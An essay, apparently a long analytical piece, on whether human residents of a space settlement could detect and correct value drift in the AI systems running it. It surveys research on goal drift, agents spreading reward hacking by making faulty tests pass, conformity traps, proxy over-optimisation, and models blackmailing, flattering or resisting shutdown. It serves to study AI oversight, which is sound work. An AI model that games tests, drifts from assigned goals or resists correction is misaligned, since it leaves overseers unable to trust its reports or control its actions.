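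People may not use such tools sparingly, even if most would want their beliefs to hold up against the facts. Many care more about a belief at the centre of their lives than about believing whatever they would believe if they knew more. If an AI told them that their faith was mistaken, they might well replace the AI.

Insulation would protect a settlement against changes from outside, like those that reached Tikopia and Peri, but not against changes that begin within it, like the killings on Pitcairn and the Hutterites' lapses into private property. It would also block changes the founders would have endorsed. If scientists on Earth discovered that some machines suffer, a filter set to protect the founders' charter might delete evidence the founders would have wanted to see.

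Someone also has to decide what the filter lets through. If each generation adjusts it to current opinion, it will drift with the residents' values. If nobody may adjust it, the residents' values depend on a machine they can't correct. The machines would then be keeping people's values steady, and people would no longer be doing that for the machines.

### The missing cases

Most settlements that historians can study are ones that lasted. When the mutineers reached Pitcairn, they found stone platforms and carved figures left by Polynesians who had disappeared long before, and nobody knows how those people's values changed. Robert Owen's New Harmony, a socialist community of nearly a thousand people in Indiana, broke up in 1827 after about two years. The Hutterite colonies are also a selected group. Of the Hutterites who emigrated in the 1870s, roughly twice as many chose private farms as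 joined the colonies, and most of the farmers' descendants became Mennonites. Counting only the colonies makes common ownership look much more durable than it was.

The loss of Norse Greenland is important because its population, a few thousand at most, was about the size that Smith recommends for a space settlement. The colony lasted from the 980s until some time in the fifteenth century. The settlers built stone churches, and some were buried in clothes that followed European fashions. Chemical analysis of their bones shows that they ate more and more seafood, including seals, so they changed at least some of their habits, although writers used to blame their disappearance on a refusal to give up European ways. The colony died out even though the settlers seem to have kept their religion for over four centuries.

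None of these communities was fully isolated. Ships brought bishops and fashions to Greenland, Pitcairn had regular visitors after its early years, and the Amish shop in ordinary towns. McKenzie and Punske note that many Polynesian islands exchanged goods and visits with one another. Similarly, a space settlement could still receive news from Earth. But radio carries only ideas, whereas ships also brought spouses, settlers and soldiers, and sometimes took unhappy people away.

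A more basic problem is that all of these settlements had human residents. To find out whether human residents slow drift, we would need to compare these settlements with ones run by machines alone, and none has existed.

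## What changes in AI systems would people need to catch?

Nobody has run a settlement with machines alone, but researchers have observed what happens to the goals of AI systems in smaller settings. Most of these systems are language models working as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks on their own. Their goals can change during a long task, from one generation of models to the next, and through contact with other agents. Even when a goal stays the same, machines can do damage by pursuing a measurable stand-in for it too hard. Residents could correct only what they noticed, and without special instruments they would mostly notice changes in their food, air and habitat.

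### Goals that move during a task

Goal drift is an AI system's movement away from the goal it was given. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each agent a written goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the fund's companies low, and had it trade for a series of quarters. In some runs, the agent received news of richer rivals and emails from unhappy investors, but no message told it to change its goal. In others, they instructed it to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions.

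The drift score is the share of its budget an agent spends on the right stocks in an undisturbed run, minus the share it spends on them under pressure. An agent that spends 80% undisturbed and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Bluntly reminding them that this was their only goal removed most of the drift.

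Returning to an old goal was harder. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest of the four models, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold. All the models drifted more by failing to act than by taking the wrong action.

Arike and colleagues suspect the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. When filler text of the same length replaced the profit-chasing period, drift mostly fell, so a long gap after the instructions wasn't enough to cause the drift. When random strings replaced the agents' earlier replies, drift increased with the number of strings. The evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

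Newer models drift much less on their own. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran the same simulation with models from 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. But when those models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already moved away from its goal, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. In a longer test with a change of goals, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old holdings.

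A settlement's machines would constantly take over unfinished work from older machines, so the takeover result matters more there than the good scores models get when working alone. A new housing controller might assign every new cabin as the charter requires but leave an unfair distribution of the old ones in place for centuries.

The direction of drift also matters. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a rule and 12 tasks, and planted comments in the code that argued against the rule. When GPT-5 mini was told to put efficiency ahead of security, it was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth task, but it mostly kept the opposite rule. Training had apparently left it with a preference for security that pulled its behaviour back regardless of instructions, much as inherited psychology might in people.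 That would help a settlement only if the trained preferences matched the charter, and they vary between models. Grok Code Fast 1, for example, drifted away from protecting users' privacy.

Some departures from instructions might even be welcome. Menon and colleagues also told agents in a simulated emergency room to put insured patients first, while the agents received messages urging them to start with the sickest. Many founders would be glad to see an agent follow those messages instead of its instructions.

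On much longer tasks, AI agents perform erratically. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes producing over 20 million tokens (words or parts of words). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. The survey also warns that when an agent compresses its notes to save space, it can lose constraints without any sign of the loss.

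Residents would notice a breakdown quickly, because the heating would fail or the meals would stop. But they wouldn't feel the loss of a rule that hadn't been needed yet. Suppose that while food is plentiful, the promise to feed everyone, regardless of usefulness, is lost from the food controller's notes. Everyone would still be fed, so residents would see no difference until the first shortage.

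### Goals that move between generations of models

Over 10,000 years a settlement would replace its models many times, and the new ones would probably learn partly from text the old ones had written. This is iterated learning with models instead of children as the learners.

The simplest experiments pass a text from model to model without training anything. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that small biases can add up along the chain and pull the text towards particular forms. This effect was stronger for toxicity than for length. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Geng, Mohamed and colleagues had models rephrase or translate the same sentences repeatedly. Some chains settled on a few recurring sentences, while others kept producing new ones.

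In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two models over ten generations, each generation on text from the one before. Rare expressions disappeared first. The link between the form of sentences and their meaning grew more systematic for three generations, then weakened to below its starting level. Keeping a random 70% of the text in each generation didn't prevent this decline, but keeping the 70% most useful to a reader, for example for answering questions, did. This suggests that models trained this way can avoid the decline when a reader has to use their text. The study measured language rather than values, and its reader was another model, so the reader needn't be a person.

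In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to values. They gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstition about luck and contempt for people, then repeatedly trained a fresh copy of the original model on the latest model's output. The traits mostly persisted or faded. In 270 trials that used free-form documents, a trait grew stronger only 12 times. Where traits did grow, the models usually made less sense. One very superstitious model ended up answering mainly in lucky emojis, which residents would almost certainly notice.

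Residents could easily miss the exception. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Roe and colleagues started each training cycle from the previous cycle's model and always marked the latest model's answers as better than the original model's. Superstition about luck and a gushing, mystical tone grew from cycle to cycle, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers stayed fairly coherent for much of the way. Most of this growth disappeared when every cycle started from the original model instead. The experiment represents users who keep preferring the newest version, so residents who liked a slightly more flattering assistant every year could cause this kind of drift themselves and notice only that the assistant kept getting nicer.

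*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found a less reassuring result. Every model it tested became less safe after training on data the model had generated itself, and the losses grew as training continued. This may be compatible with Roe and colleagues' finding that traits tended to fade, since the caution that developers train into a model is also a trait. In their chains that restarted from the original model, each restart would have restored that caution.

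Models can also change without any training. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own standing instructions in 54 runs. Two Claude models always decided they had finished, usually after a few revisions, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs and once reached 101 rounds. Commitments to honesty, clarity and curiosity survived even as the wording kept changing. That is encouraging, but Stroganov measured what the instructions said, and a machine's instructions might still contain the charter's promises long after it had stopped acting on them.

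Companies have released many generations of language models, with people choosing the training and approving every release. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation fell from one generation to the next at OpenAI and rose at Google, and neither the models' growing abilities nor the companies' announced changes would have predicted this. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families became more concentrated over successive releases. Some of these changes may have been deliberate, but human control at every step didn't keep the models' values from changing.

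No experiment has followed a long enough chain of AI updates to show what would happen in a settlement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether goals last through a long series of updates in which AI systems also revise how they improve themselves. The judge that picks the updates may change too. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that a judge trained on its own past choices can reinforce its blind spots, so the standard it applies can drift.

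Reading what the machines write might not help much. Models have sometimes picked up a trait, such as an obsession with cats, by training on number sequences produced by a model that had it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this to a common method of adjusting models that uses little compute. If so, a settlement could avoid the problem. Changes in language may be harder to avoid. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studied models that learned unfamiliar tasks by trial and error, with automatic checks of their answers. Their language drifted in unpredictable directions, and copies of the same model became harder for one another to understand. The paper also proves that trainers can't limit this drift without limiting how well the model performs. If that holds for a settlement's machines, residents would have the most trouble reading the working notes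 of the machines that had learned the most new skills.

### Goals that spread between agents

A settlement's machines would work together, and a group can go wrong in ways that its members don't when they are alone.

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built simulated societies from the World Values Survey. They gave about 1,200 AI agents the backgrounds and values of real respondents and had them debate subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. Each agent had about six conversations, with a memory of the earlier ones. Another model judged what values each agent had expressed. On the stricter of two measures, the values of 1.9% of the agents drifted when they ran on GPT-4o, compared with 3.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% on Gemma-4-E4B.

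The population as a whole ended up very different from the one Atif and colleagues had specified. At the start, 10.3% of the profiles combined traditional values with a strong concern for security. By the end, the share was 18.4% with GPT-4o and 39.2% with Gemma. The share of agents with moderate values on both of the survey's scales fell from 19.8% to 13.0% with GPT-4o and to 6.6% with Gemma.

Drift can't explain most of that. If 6.4% of the agents changed, they could have raised any group's share by about 6 points at most, but with Gemma the traditional, security-minded group grew by 29 points. The main cause was that over half of the agents never expressed their assigned values. To catch this, a settlement would have needed to compare its machines with what the founders asked for, because they would have looked very stable when compared only with their own first day of work.

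Pressure to agree can also keep a group holding an opinion its members wouldn't choose alone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told one agent at a time what all the others thought and asked which of two opinions it supported. They tried nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. In nearly every case, a single formula gave the chance that an agent would choose the first opinion: ½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]. *m* is the current majority, from −1 when everybody supports the second opinion to +1 when everybody supports the first. β is conformity, *h* is the agent's own leaning, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1.

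Suppose a settlement's machines have a β of 2 and an *h* of 0.1 in favour of equal rations. When opinion is evenly divided, each machine chooses equal rations 60% of the time. But if nearly all the machines have come to support rations based on usefulness, the formula has a second stable point where about 97% keep supporting them, because each machine sees such a large majority. The group would return to equal rations by itself only if each machine chose equal rations more than about 74% of the time when opinion was evenly divided.

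A trap like this was possible for over 60% of the opinion pairs with the model Gemma 3 27B, and for about 30% with ChatGPT. In one run, 35 agents that never changed their minds joined a group of 50, shifted its opinion and then left, and the group kept the new opinion. Where the models leaned strongly, as they did towards renewable energy, even 225 such agents made no lasting difference. A temporary shortage could permanently change a settlement in the same way, even if no single machine remembered the shortage.

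Cheating also spreads. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests contained a mistake that made any correct program fail. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could honestly accept the failure or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by making the test pass anyway.

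Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. The effect was large for every OpenAI model in the study. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

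Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. Agents seem to have taken the record as permission to cheat and learned from it a method that worked. A warning from an honest teammate helped a good deal if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

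Vaid also planted one cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after the first cheating appeared, the share of cheats had grown from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating that spreads on one task doesn't always carry over to the next.

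Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) that cheating passes through shared code, shared memory and written plans, and that weak models can pass it to stronger ones. In their tests, Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats and GPT-5.5 almost never did. This is roughly the reverse of Vaid's ranking, so founders couldn't just pick a supplier with a clean record. When the tasks were of mixed difficulty, honest solutions gradually crowded out the cheats. On hard tasks, several chains of agents kept cheating after the agent that cheated first had left. In one of them, the justifications for cheating grew more persuasive, so someone who read only the latest version would see a better excuse than the original.

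Harmful ideas spread less easily between AI agents than harmless ones. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) bred ideas to pass between agents and released them into small programming teams. A love of whales spread more easily than a belief that AI should rule people, and a short warning made agents almost immune. More capable models tended to resist better, though not always. Kulveit worries that a culture carried by machines would have no reason to spare people. For now, training seems to give machines some resistance to ideas hostile to people, but nobody has tested how long that resistance lasts.

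Residents would notice a cheat in the software once something they used stopped working. If an air-quality program passed its tests without measuring the air properly, people would get headaches. A cheat in the software for a reserve pump could stay hidden until the main pump failed, perhaps generations later, and by then the machines might have copied it into everything else. Residents also wouldn't see most of the messages the machines sent one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says it is plausible that AI agents will interact with one another more than people interact with each other or with agents.

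### When a good measure stops working

Over-optimisation means pursuing a measurable stand-in for a goal so hard that the goal itself suffers. This can happen without any change in anyone's goals, so a check for drift could miss it.

Suppose machines choose between plans for improving residents' lives. They can't observe a plan's true value, so they use a score, such as the answers they expect residents to give in a wellbeing survey. The score is the true value plus an error. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Half the variation in scores then comes from error, so a plan's true value is, on average, half its score. A plan that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 8 is worth 4. As the machines search through more plans, the highest score they find tends to rise, and so does the gap between that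 score and the plan's true value.

Even so, the plan with the highest score is the best choice, though it may not be when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors happen much more often than they would under a bell curve. Suppose one plan in a thousand has a flaw that makes its typical error ten times as large. For example, the plan might make residents answer surveys cheerfully however they feel.

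| Score | Average true value, no flawed plans | Chance that the plan is flawed | Average true value, some flawed plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.04% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.7% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 49% | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 99.9% | 0.1 |

Up to a score of about 4, the rare flaw hardly matters. By 8, nearly every plan owes its score to the flaw and is worth little more than a plan picked at random. If the errors have a heavy enough tail, the average true value keeps falling towards the random level as the score rises, so the machines would look most successful when their scores no longer indicated how good their plans were.

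Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that language models would pursue one number and ignore everything else. He argues that they have no drives of their own and have absorbed many human values from their training text. But Vaid's agents pursued a passing grade without needing such a drive. When agents worked alone and read that passing code would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. When agents worked in teams, hadn't read that sentence, and had no earlier work to look at, only 4 of 68 cheated.

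Residents can check survey results against their own experience. If a plan scores well only because it distorts the survey, they will notice that their meals, for example, haven't improved. They are much worse at judging things that nobody feels yet, such as the variety in the seed bank or the supply of spare parts for the next century. AI systems judged on this year's comfort could deplete both while residents enjoyed the benefits.

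### Do people know when to stop?

Some people hope that residents would also limit excess simply by being human. Human appetites are varied, and most can be satisfied. Someone who has eaten a large dinner doesn't want another, and starts to care about sleep or company instead. Heylighen cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who thought that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits, and a healthy body does roughly that.

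The example of the plans shows why this could help. If residents accept the first plan that scores above 2, it has about a 1 in 190 chance of being flawed, and its average true value is 1.3. If machines search a million plans and take the highest-scoring one, it is almost certainly flawed and worth about 0.3. So, provided that somebody stops the search, settling for a "good enough" plan gives a better result than searching as hard as possible.

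People have often failed to limit what they take. The Polynesians who settled New Zealand hunted the moa, a family of large flightless birds, to extinction within about two centuries. They had no financial markets and each person could eat only so much, but a growing population was enough to wipe out the birds. In 1992 Canada closed the Newfoundland cod fishery because so few fish were left, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. The crews had caught far more cod than their families could eat because they could sell the rest, and people can accumulate money without limit. People also compete for rank, which more production can't satisfy, because one person can rise only if another falls.

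People also chase measures. Heylighen's examples are teachers who prepare pupils for the exam at the expense of understanding, and researchers who split their findings into as many papers as possible. In 2011 state investigators reported cheating on standardised tests in 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools they examined, and named 178 teachers and principals, many of whom had corrected their pupils' answers. Like the agents in Vaid's teams, they worked in a system that rewarded a passing score and among colleagues who were already cheating.

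Satiable appetites therefore limit what each person consumes, but they do little to limit what a population or an institution takes. A sealed habitat would help, because settlers who overused their water would soon be thirsty and have nowhere else to go, whereas the Newfoundland crews could look for other work when the cod ran out. Residents would probably be quick to stop any excess that hurt them within a few years, but they would be much slower if the harm fell on their great-grandchildren.

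The machines also don't feel this limit. A resident has had enough after one dinner, but the machine that plans the dinners can't detect that unless the resident speaks up. If the machines learn from complaints, the number of complaints becomes another score to lower, and they can lower it without improving the dinners, because residents who have learned to expect less also complain less.

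## Which values depend on having a body?

Pain, hunger, touch, illness, child-rearing and death are embodied concerns, meaning that they matter to people because people have living bodies. A machine that plans dinners can learn from text that people hate being hungry, but it has never been hungry. If such concerns fade without bodies, a settlement of machines might keep using the founders' words after it stopped caring about what they meant.

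Suppose a settlement's charter forbids killing, and its machine minds are backed up daily. Destroying one erases only a day's memories, so the courts come to punish it with a small fine, about as severely as theft. The founders might well accept that, since the victim can be restored the same day. But if the courts then impose the same fine on a machine that kills a human resident, the rule has lost most of its intended meaning, even though its wording hasn't changed.

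### Why values might need a body

Heylighen traces values back to the fragility of living things. A cell dies if it stops rebuilding itself from what it takes in, so it has to tell what helps it from what harms it. Its membrane does this by admitting nutrients and keeping out toxins. Animals evolved warnings that come before the harm, such as a bitter taste that makes them spit out a berry before it can poison them. Heylighen thinks that even abstract values such as fairness and beauty are partly rooted in such instincts.

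Heylighen contrasts these inherent values with the "acquired preferences" that AI systems get from text and feedback. If a data centre loses power, the AI running there stops without trying to restore the supply. He doubts that a robot body would change this, because robots are mostly hard, inert material and need little except a charged battery.

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, complain that people who build intelligent machines tend to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. They propose machines that have something to lose and that aim to preserve themselves by keeping their internal state within safe limits, as a body does with its temperature. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, explains that a written description of a machine's internal state wouldn't be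 enough, because the machine can ignore or overwrite a sentence saying its battery is empty but can't ignore the empty battery itself. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) also recommends internal self-regulation for AI, without claiming that the machines would feel anything.

This would give a machine a reason to look after itself, but not yet a reason to look after others. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose one in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They argue that a vulnerable agent does best in the long run by keeping many options open, and that other agents can add to its options or take them away. The agent therefore benefits from keeping reliable partners healthy, and may come to treat them as part of itself.

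That argument depends on the agent needing its partners, but machines that can run a settlement alone don't need the residents. Christov-Moore and colleagues also accept that a machine built to preserve itself might resist being switched off. Founders who gave their machines bodily needs, hoping to make them kind, might instead create competitors for the power supply.

### Understanding, being moved and having a stake

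When a child breaks her arm, the doctor understands the pain, her father is moved by it, and the child's own welfare is at stake. A person can have understanding, sympathy or a personal stake without the other two, and the argument that a body is necessary looks different for each.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used a simulation to separate understanding another's need from being moved by it. Each of two agents had a high or low energy level. Only one had food, and at each step it could eat or pass the food to its partner. If it passed the food while its energy was high, its energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low. An agent that cared only about its own energy rarely shared, and letting it see its partner's energy level made no difference. It shared only when Yoshida and Man added the partner's hunger, at half weight, to the quantity it was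 trying to reduce.

Seeing a partner's hunger wasn't enough, because an agent that gives that hunger no weight never gains by sharing, however well it understands that the partner is starving. An agent is about 2.9 units worse off with low energy than with high energy. Looking one step ahead, an agent with high energy that passes its food expects to lose 10% of that, or 0.29. If the partner is hungry, the agent also gains 2.9 times the weight it gives to the partner's hunger. It therefore gains overall if the weight is above 0.1.

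In a harder version, the agent had to carry the food to its partner and infer the partner's hunger from outward expressions. It could learn to make this inference from how its own expressions matched its own energy. The table shows the average number of steps before either agent's energy left the safe range.

| What the agent with food had | After learning from its own body | Without that learning |
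|---|---|---|
| Information about the partner only | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| A share in the partner's hunger only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

The results without learning varied widely between runs, but having a similar body seems to have helped the agent read its partner. The agent cared about its partner because of the weight Yoshida and Man set, not because of its body. Designers could give the same weight to a machine that never got hungry, and it would have less reason to keep the food.

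### Pain

The few people born unable to feel pain offer a partial test of whether someone must have felt pain to care about it. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) compared them with other people. Those who couldn't feel pain knew as much about which situations would hurt, and were about as good at recognising pain in faces. But when they watched videos of painful accidents in which nobody winced or cried out, they rated the pain lower and had weaker emotional reactions. Those among them with more emotional empathy rated the pain higher, so their empathy seems to have partly made up for the missing experience. Machines might similarly overlook a resident who suffers quietly, even if they respond well to one who screams.

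These people are only a rough guide to machines, since they still have human emotions and most other bodily feelings. Painkillers allow a different test. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes a trial in which students took either 1,000 mg of acetaminophen (paracetamol) or a placebo, then heard blasts of loud noise. Those who took the drug found the noise less unpleasant, thought it would bother other people less, and felt less concern for those who had to hear it.

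Later results are weaker. *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) compared 45 people who took a dummy pill they believed was a strong painkiller with 45 who took nothing. Participants could squeeze a hand grip to reduce the number of electric shocks another person was apparently going to receive. The pill group chose to help less often than the other group, but only when the effort would spare the person a single shock. Contrary to the prediction, the pill group didn't report clearly less empathy.

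In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) gave 35 people a drug that blocks the body's natural painkillers. It reduced both their own pain and their distress at someone else's, although the researchers had expected it to increase both. Participants' estimates of the other person's pain didn't clearly change, which suggests that the drug affected how strongly they felt about that pain more than how well they understood it. Braunstein and colleagues caution that the earlier placebo findings on empathy all came from their own laboratory.

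Suffering doesn't always increase concern for others. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports that people with spinal cord injuries scored lower than healthy people on concern for others, and that chronic pain seemed to make them less inclined to help. A person's own pain probably affects how strongly they respond to other people's pain, but the effect is modest and can go in either direction.

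### Food, touch and children

Heylighen retells the legend of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, forgetting that he needed to eat and liked to hug his family. People rarely write such needs down because having a body makes them obvious. A machine might give residents a nutritionally complete paste without accounting for the conversations families had over dinner.

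Touch is easy to overlook for the same reason. In the 1950s, the psychologist Harry Harlow gave infant monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. Even when only the wire one gave milk, the infants spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. A designer who thought only about feeding would have missed this need for touch. Discovering the need required bodies, but Harlow's result has been in textbooks for decades, so a language model can know about it without having skin.

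Looking after children may also depend on bodies because the work changes the people who do it. Lee Gettler and colleagues followed 624 young men in the Philippines and reported in 2011 that testosterone fell sharply in those who became fathers. It was lowest in fathers who spent at least three hours a day on child care. Adoptive parents also come to love children they have no biological tie to, so daily care may produce much of the attachment. If machines did all the feeding and comforting in a settlement, adults with ordinary human bodies might still grow less attached to children.

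### Illness and disgust

Disgust helps people avoid disease and poison, and many psychologists have thought it also shapes moral judgment. In a well-known experiment with 57 people, those who had just drunk something bitter judged other people's wrongdoing more harshly. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* reports that 11 repetitions with 1,137 people gave little or no support for this effect, and some of the results went in the opposite direction.

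*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 experiments that used bad smells, unpleasant tastes and similar methods to cause disgust. On average, disgust made moral judgments harsher by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect disappeared after Landy and Goodwin allowed for the likelihood that researchers had published successes more often than failures.

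Ordinary discomfort may explain some of the positive results. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), people put a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or lukewarm water, and the ice water group judged most harshly. *Age and moral disgust* finds that people who are more easily disgusted tend to be harsher judges, but Landy and Goodwin point out that harsh judgment could instead lead to disgust. For example, people who are strict about others' conduct may notice uncollected dog mess more, and so be disgusted more often.

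Some researchers have looked at signals inside the body instead. *Interoceptive Brain Processing Influences Moral Decision Making* reports that the brain processed heartbeats differently depending on whether people were about to follow a moral rule or choose the best overall outcome. The title claims an influence, but the difference could also be a by-product of the decision.

So there is little evidence that a passing bodily feeling changes moral judgment much. These experiments can't show whether a lifetime in a body matters, since every participant had always had a body. Losing disgust could even be an improvement. Landy and Goodwin describe a theory that people condemn some harmless sexual practices because these remind them of disease. If so, a founder who understood that might be glad to see the condemnation disappear.

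### Death and attachment to a place

Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent mortal if it can enter a state from which it can't recover. They expect such agents to be wary of anything they can't undo. A mind with backups has less to fear from a mistake, so it might take more risks with a habitat full of people who have no backups. But mortality doesn't reliably make people cautious, since some still smoke or drive drunk. Engineers can also make a machine cautious without making it mortal, for example by having it wait for approval before it does anything irreversible.

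They explain attachment to a place in a similar way. An embodied agent depends on its surroundings, so it has a reason to look after them, while software that can transmit itself to another star would lose little if the habitat failed. Yet people can love places they have never depended on. For many centuries, Jews across Europe and the Middle East prayed to return to Jerusalem, which most of them had never seen. They inherited the attachment through texts and rituals, which machines can also preserve.

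### Caring without a body

Many people care about harms they can't suffer themselves. Male doctors have devoted their careers to making childbirth safer, and most British campaigners against the slave trade had never been slaves. They understood the harm and were moved by it.

Language models can at least understand such harms. Heylighen observes that a model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost always continue with a condemnation. The models may also have something that functions partly like being moved by these harms. Zare discusses an experiment in which researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of emotions. This changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, flattered users or cheated on tasks. Zare stresses that the representations' influence on behaviour does not show that the model feels anything.

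A machine may not need a body to protect people from bodily harm. A smoke alarm, for example, protects people from smoke without having lungs. For harms that people have already identified, a well-designed machine might protect residents better than other residents would, since it doesn't get tired or distracted by pain.

The machines would know less about harms that nobody has described. Suppose a new ventilation system makes a low hum that ruins people's sleep. The machines' training text contains nothing about it, and their measurements show that the air is fine. Their knowledge of older harms could also fade as models train on one another's text, much as meaning did in Guo, Wu and Yiu's experiment.

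### What living residents would add

Residents could tell the machines about the hum. Their reports would be current evidence of what hurts and helps human bodies in conditions no earlier human had lived in. A stored copy of a human mind could describe what used to hurt, but it couldn't feel the new ventilation system.

The evidence has to come from the people affected, because having a body isn't enough to judge someone else's pain. *Individual Differences and Similarities in the Judgement of Facial Pain* cites a study in which nurses rated the pain of patients with heart disease. The ratings were accurate 60% of the time, too low 27.6% and too high 12.4%. Machines that asked patients directly might do better than nurses who guessed. The machines wouldn't need to ask thousands of residents, though a small group would miss problems that affect only a few people in a thousand.

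Residents would also have a stake in the result. A machine can report bad air once and do nothing more, while residents who can't breathe properly will keep complaining until somebody fixes it. That persistence is useful if the machines have begun trying to reduce the number of complaints instead of fixing their causes. But it protects the founders' values only where those values coincide with the residents' own comfort. If a settlement breaks its charter by rationing food according to usefulness, the useful residents still eat well and feel no physical discomfort that would alert them to the breach.

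Having a body can keep only some of a settlement's values from drifting. As long as human bodies stay the same, each generation can check the meaning of words like "cruelty" against its own experience of hunger and pain. That experience helps much less with fairness, freedom or honesty, because a society can lose much of any of these without anyone being in pain.

### Residents who rarely suffer

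Medicine might spare residents most of these experiences. *A pill as a quick solution* suggests that regular painkiller use could gradually weaken empathy, because people would share someone else's pain less often. Paracetamol leaves the body within about a day, so the proposed effect comes from the missed experiences.

History gives some reassurance that people can keep caring about a harm after it becomes rare. In 1800, roughly four in ten children worldwide died before age five, compared with fewer than one in twenty now. Parents don't seem to grieve a child's death any less because it has become rare. Residents who had never been seriously ill could probably still care about illness, as long as they could fall ill and knew what it would mean.

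Removing the capacity to suffer is riskier than removing the causes of suffering. In 2019 doctors described a Scottish woman who feels almost no pain because of a rare genetic mutation. She had often burned herself without noticing until she smelled her skin burning. A population edited to be like her would be bad at noticing hazards, even if its members were kind and attentive to one another.

Heavily modified residents could still report accurately on their own bodies, but their reports would no longer be good evidence about anyone else's. If parents edited their children to need only three hours' sleep, a twenty-hour shift might come to seem reasonable, and for those children it might be. But if someone later thawed one of the founders' embryos, the child would grow up exhausted by that schedule, among people who didn't know from experience how tiring it was.

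## Would people keep values of their own among machines?

Residents can check on machines only if they judge independently of them. Suppose a settlement's machines get one in ten hard decisions wrong by the founders' standards. Residents who learned those standards from human parents and teachers might miss a fifth of the mistakes, so they would let through mistakes in 2% of all decisions. Residents who learned right and wrong from the same machines might miss nine-tenths of the mistakes and let through 9%. If residents never object to a good decision, the first group approves 92% of decisions and the second approves 99%, so the approval rate rises as the check gets worse.

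Residents' values could also drift along with the machines', so that the two never differ much. Suppose the machines' values move steadily in one direction by one unit a century, and residents object once the gap reaches half a unit. If schooling and advice from the machines close 1% of the gap each year, residents object after about 70 years. If schooling and advice close 10% a year, the gap never exceeds a tenth of a unit, so residents never object, even after a thousand years, when the machines have moved ten units and the residents almost as far.

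### How well machines persuade people

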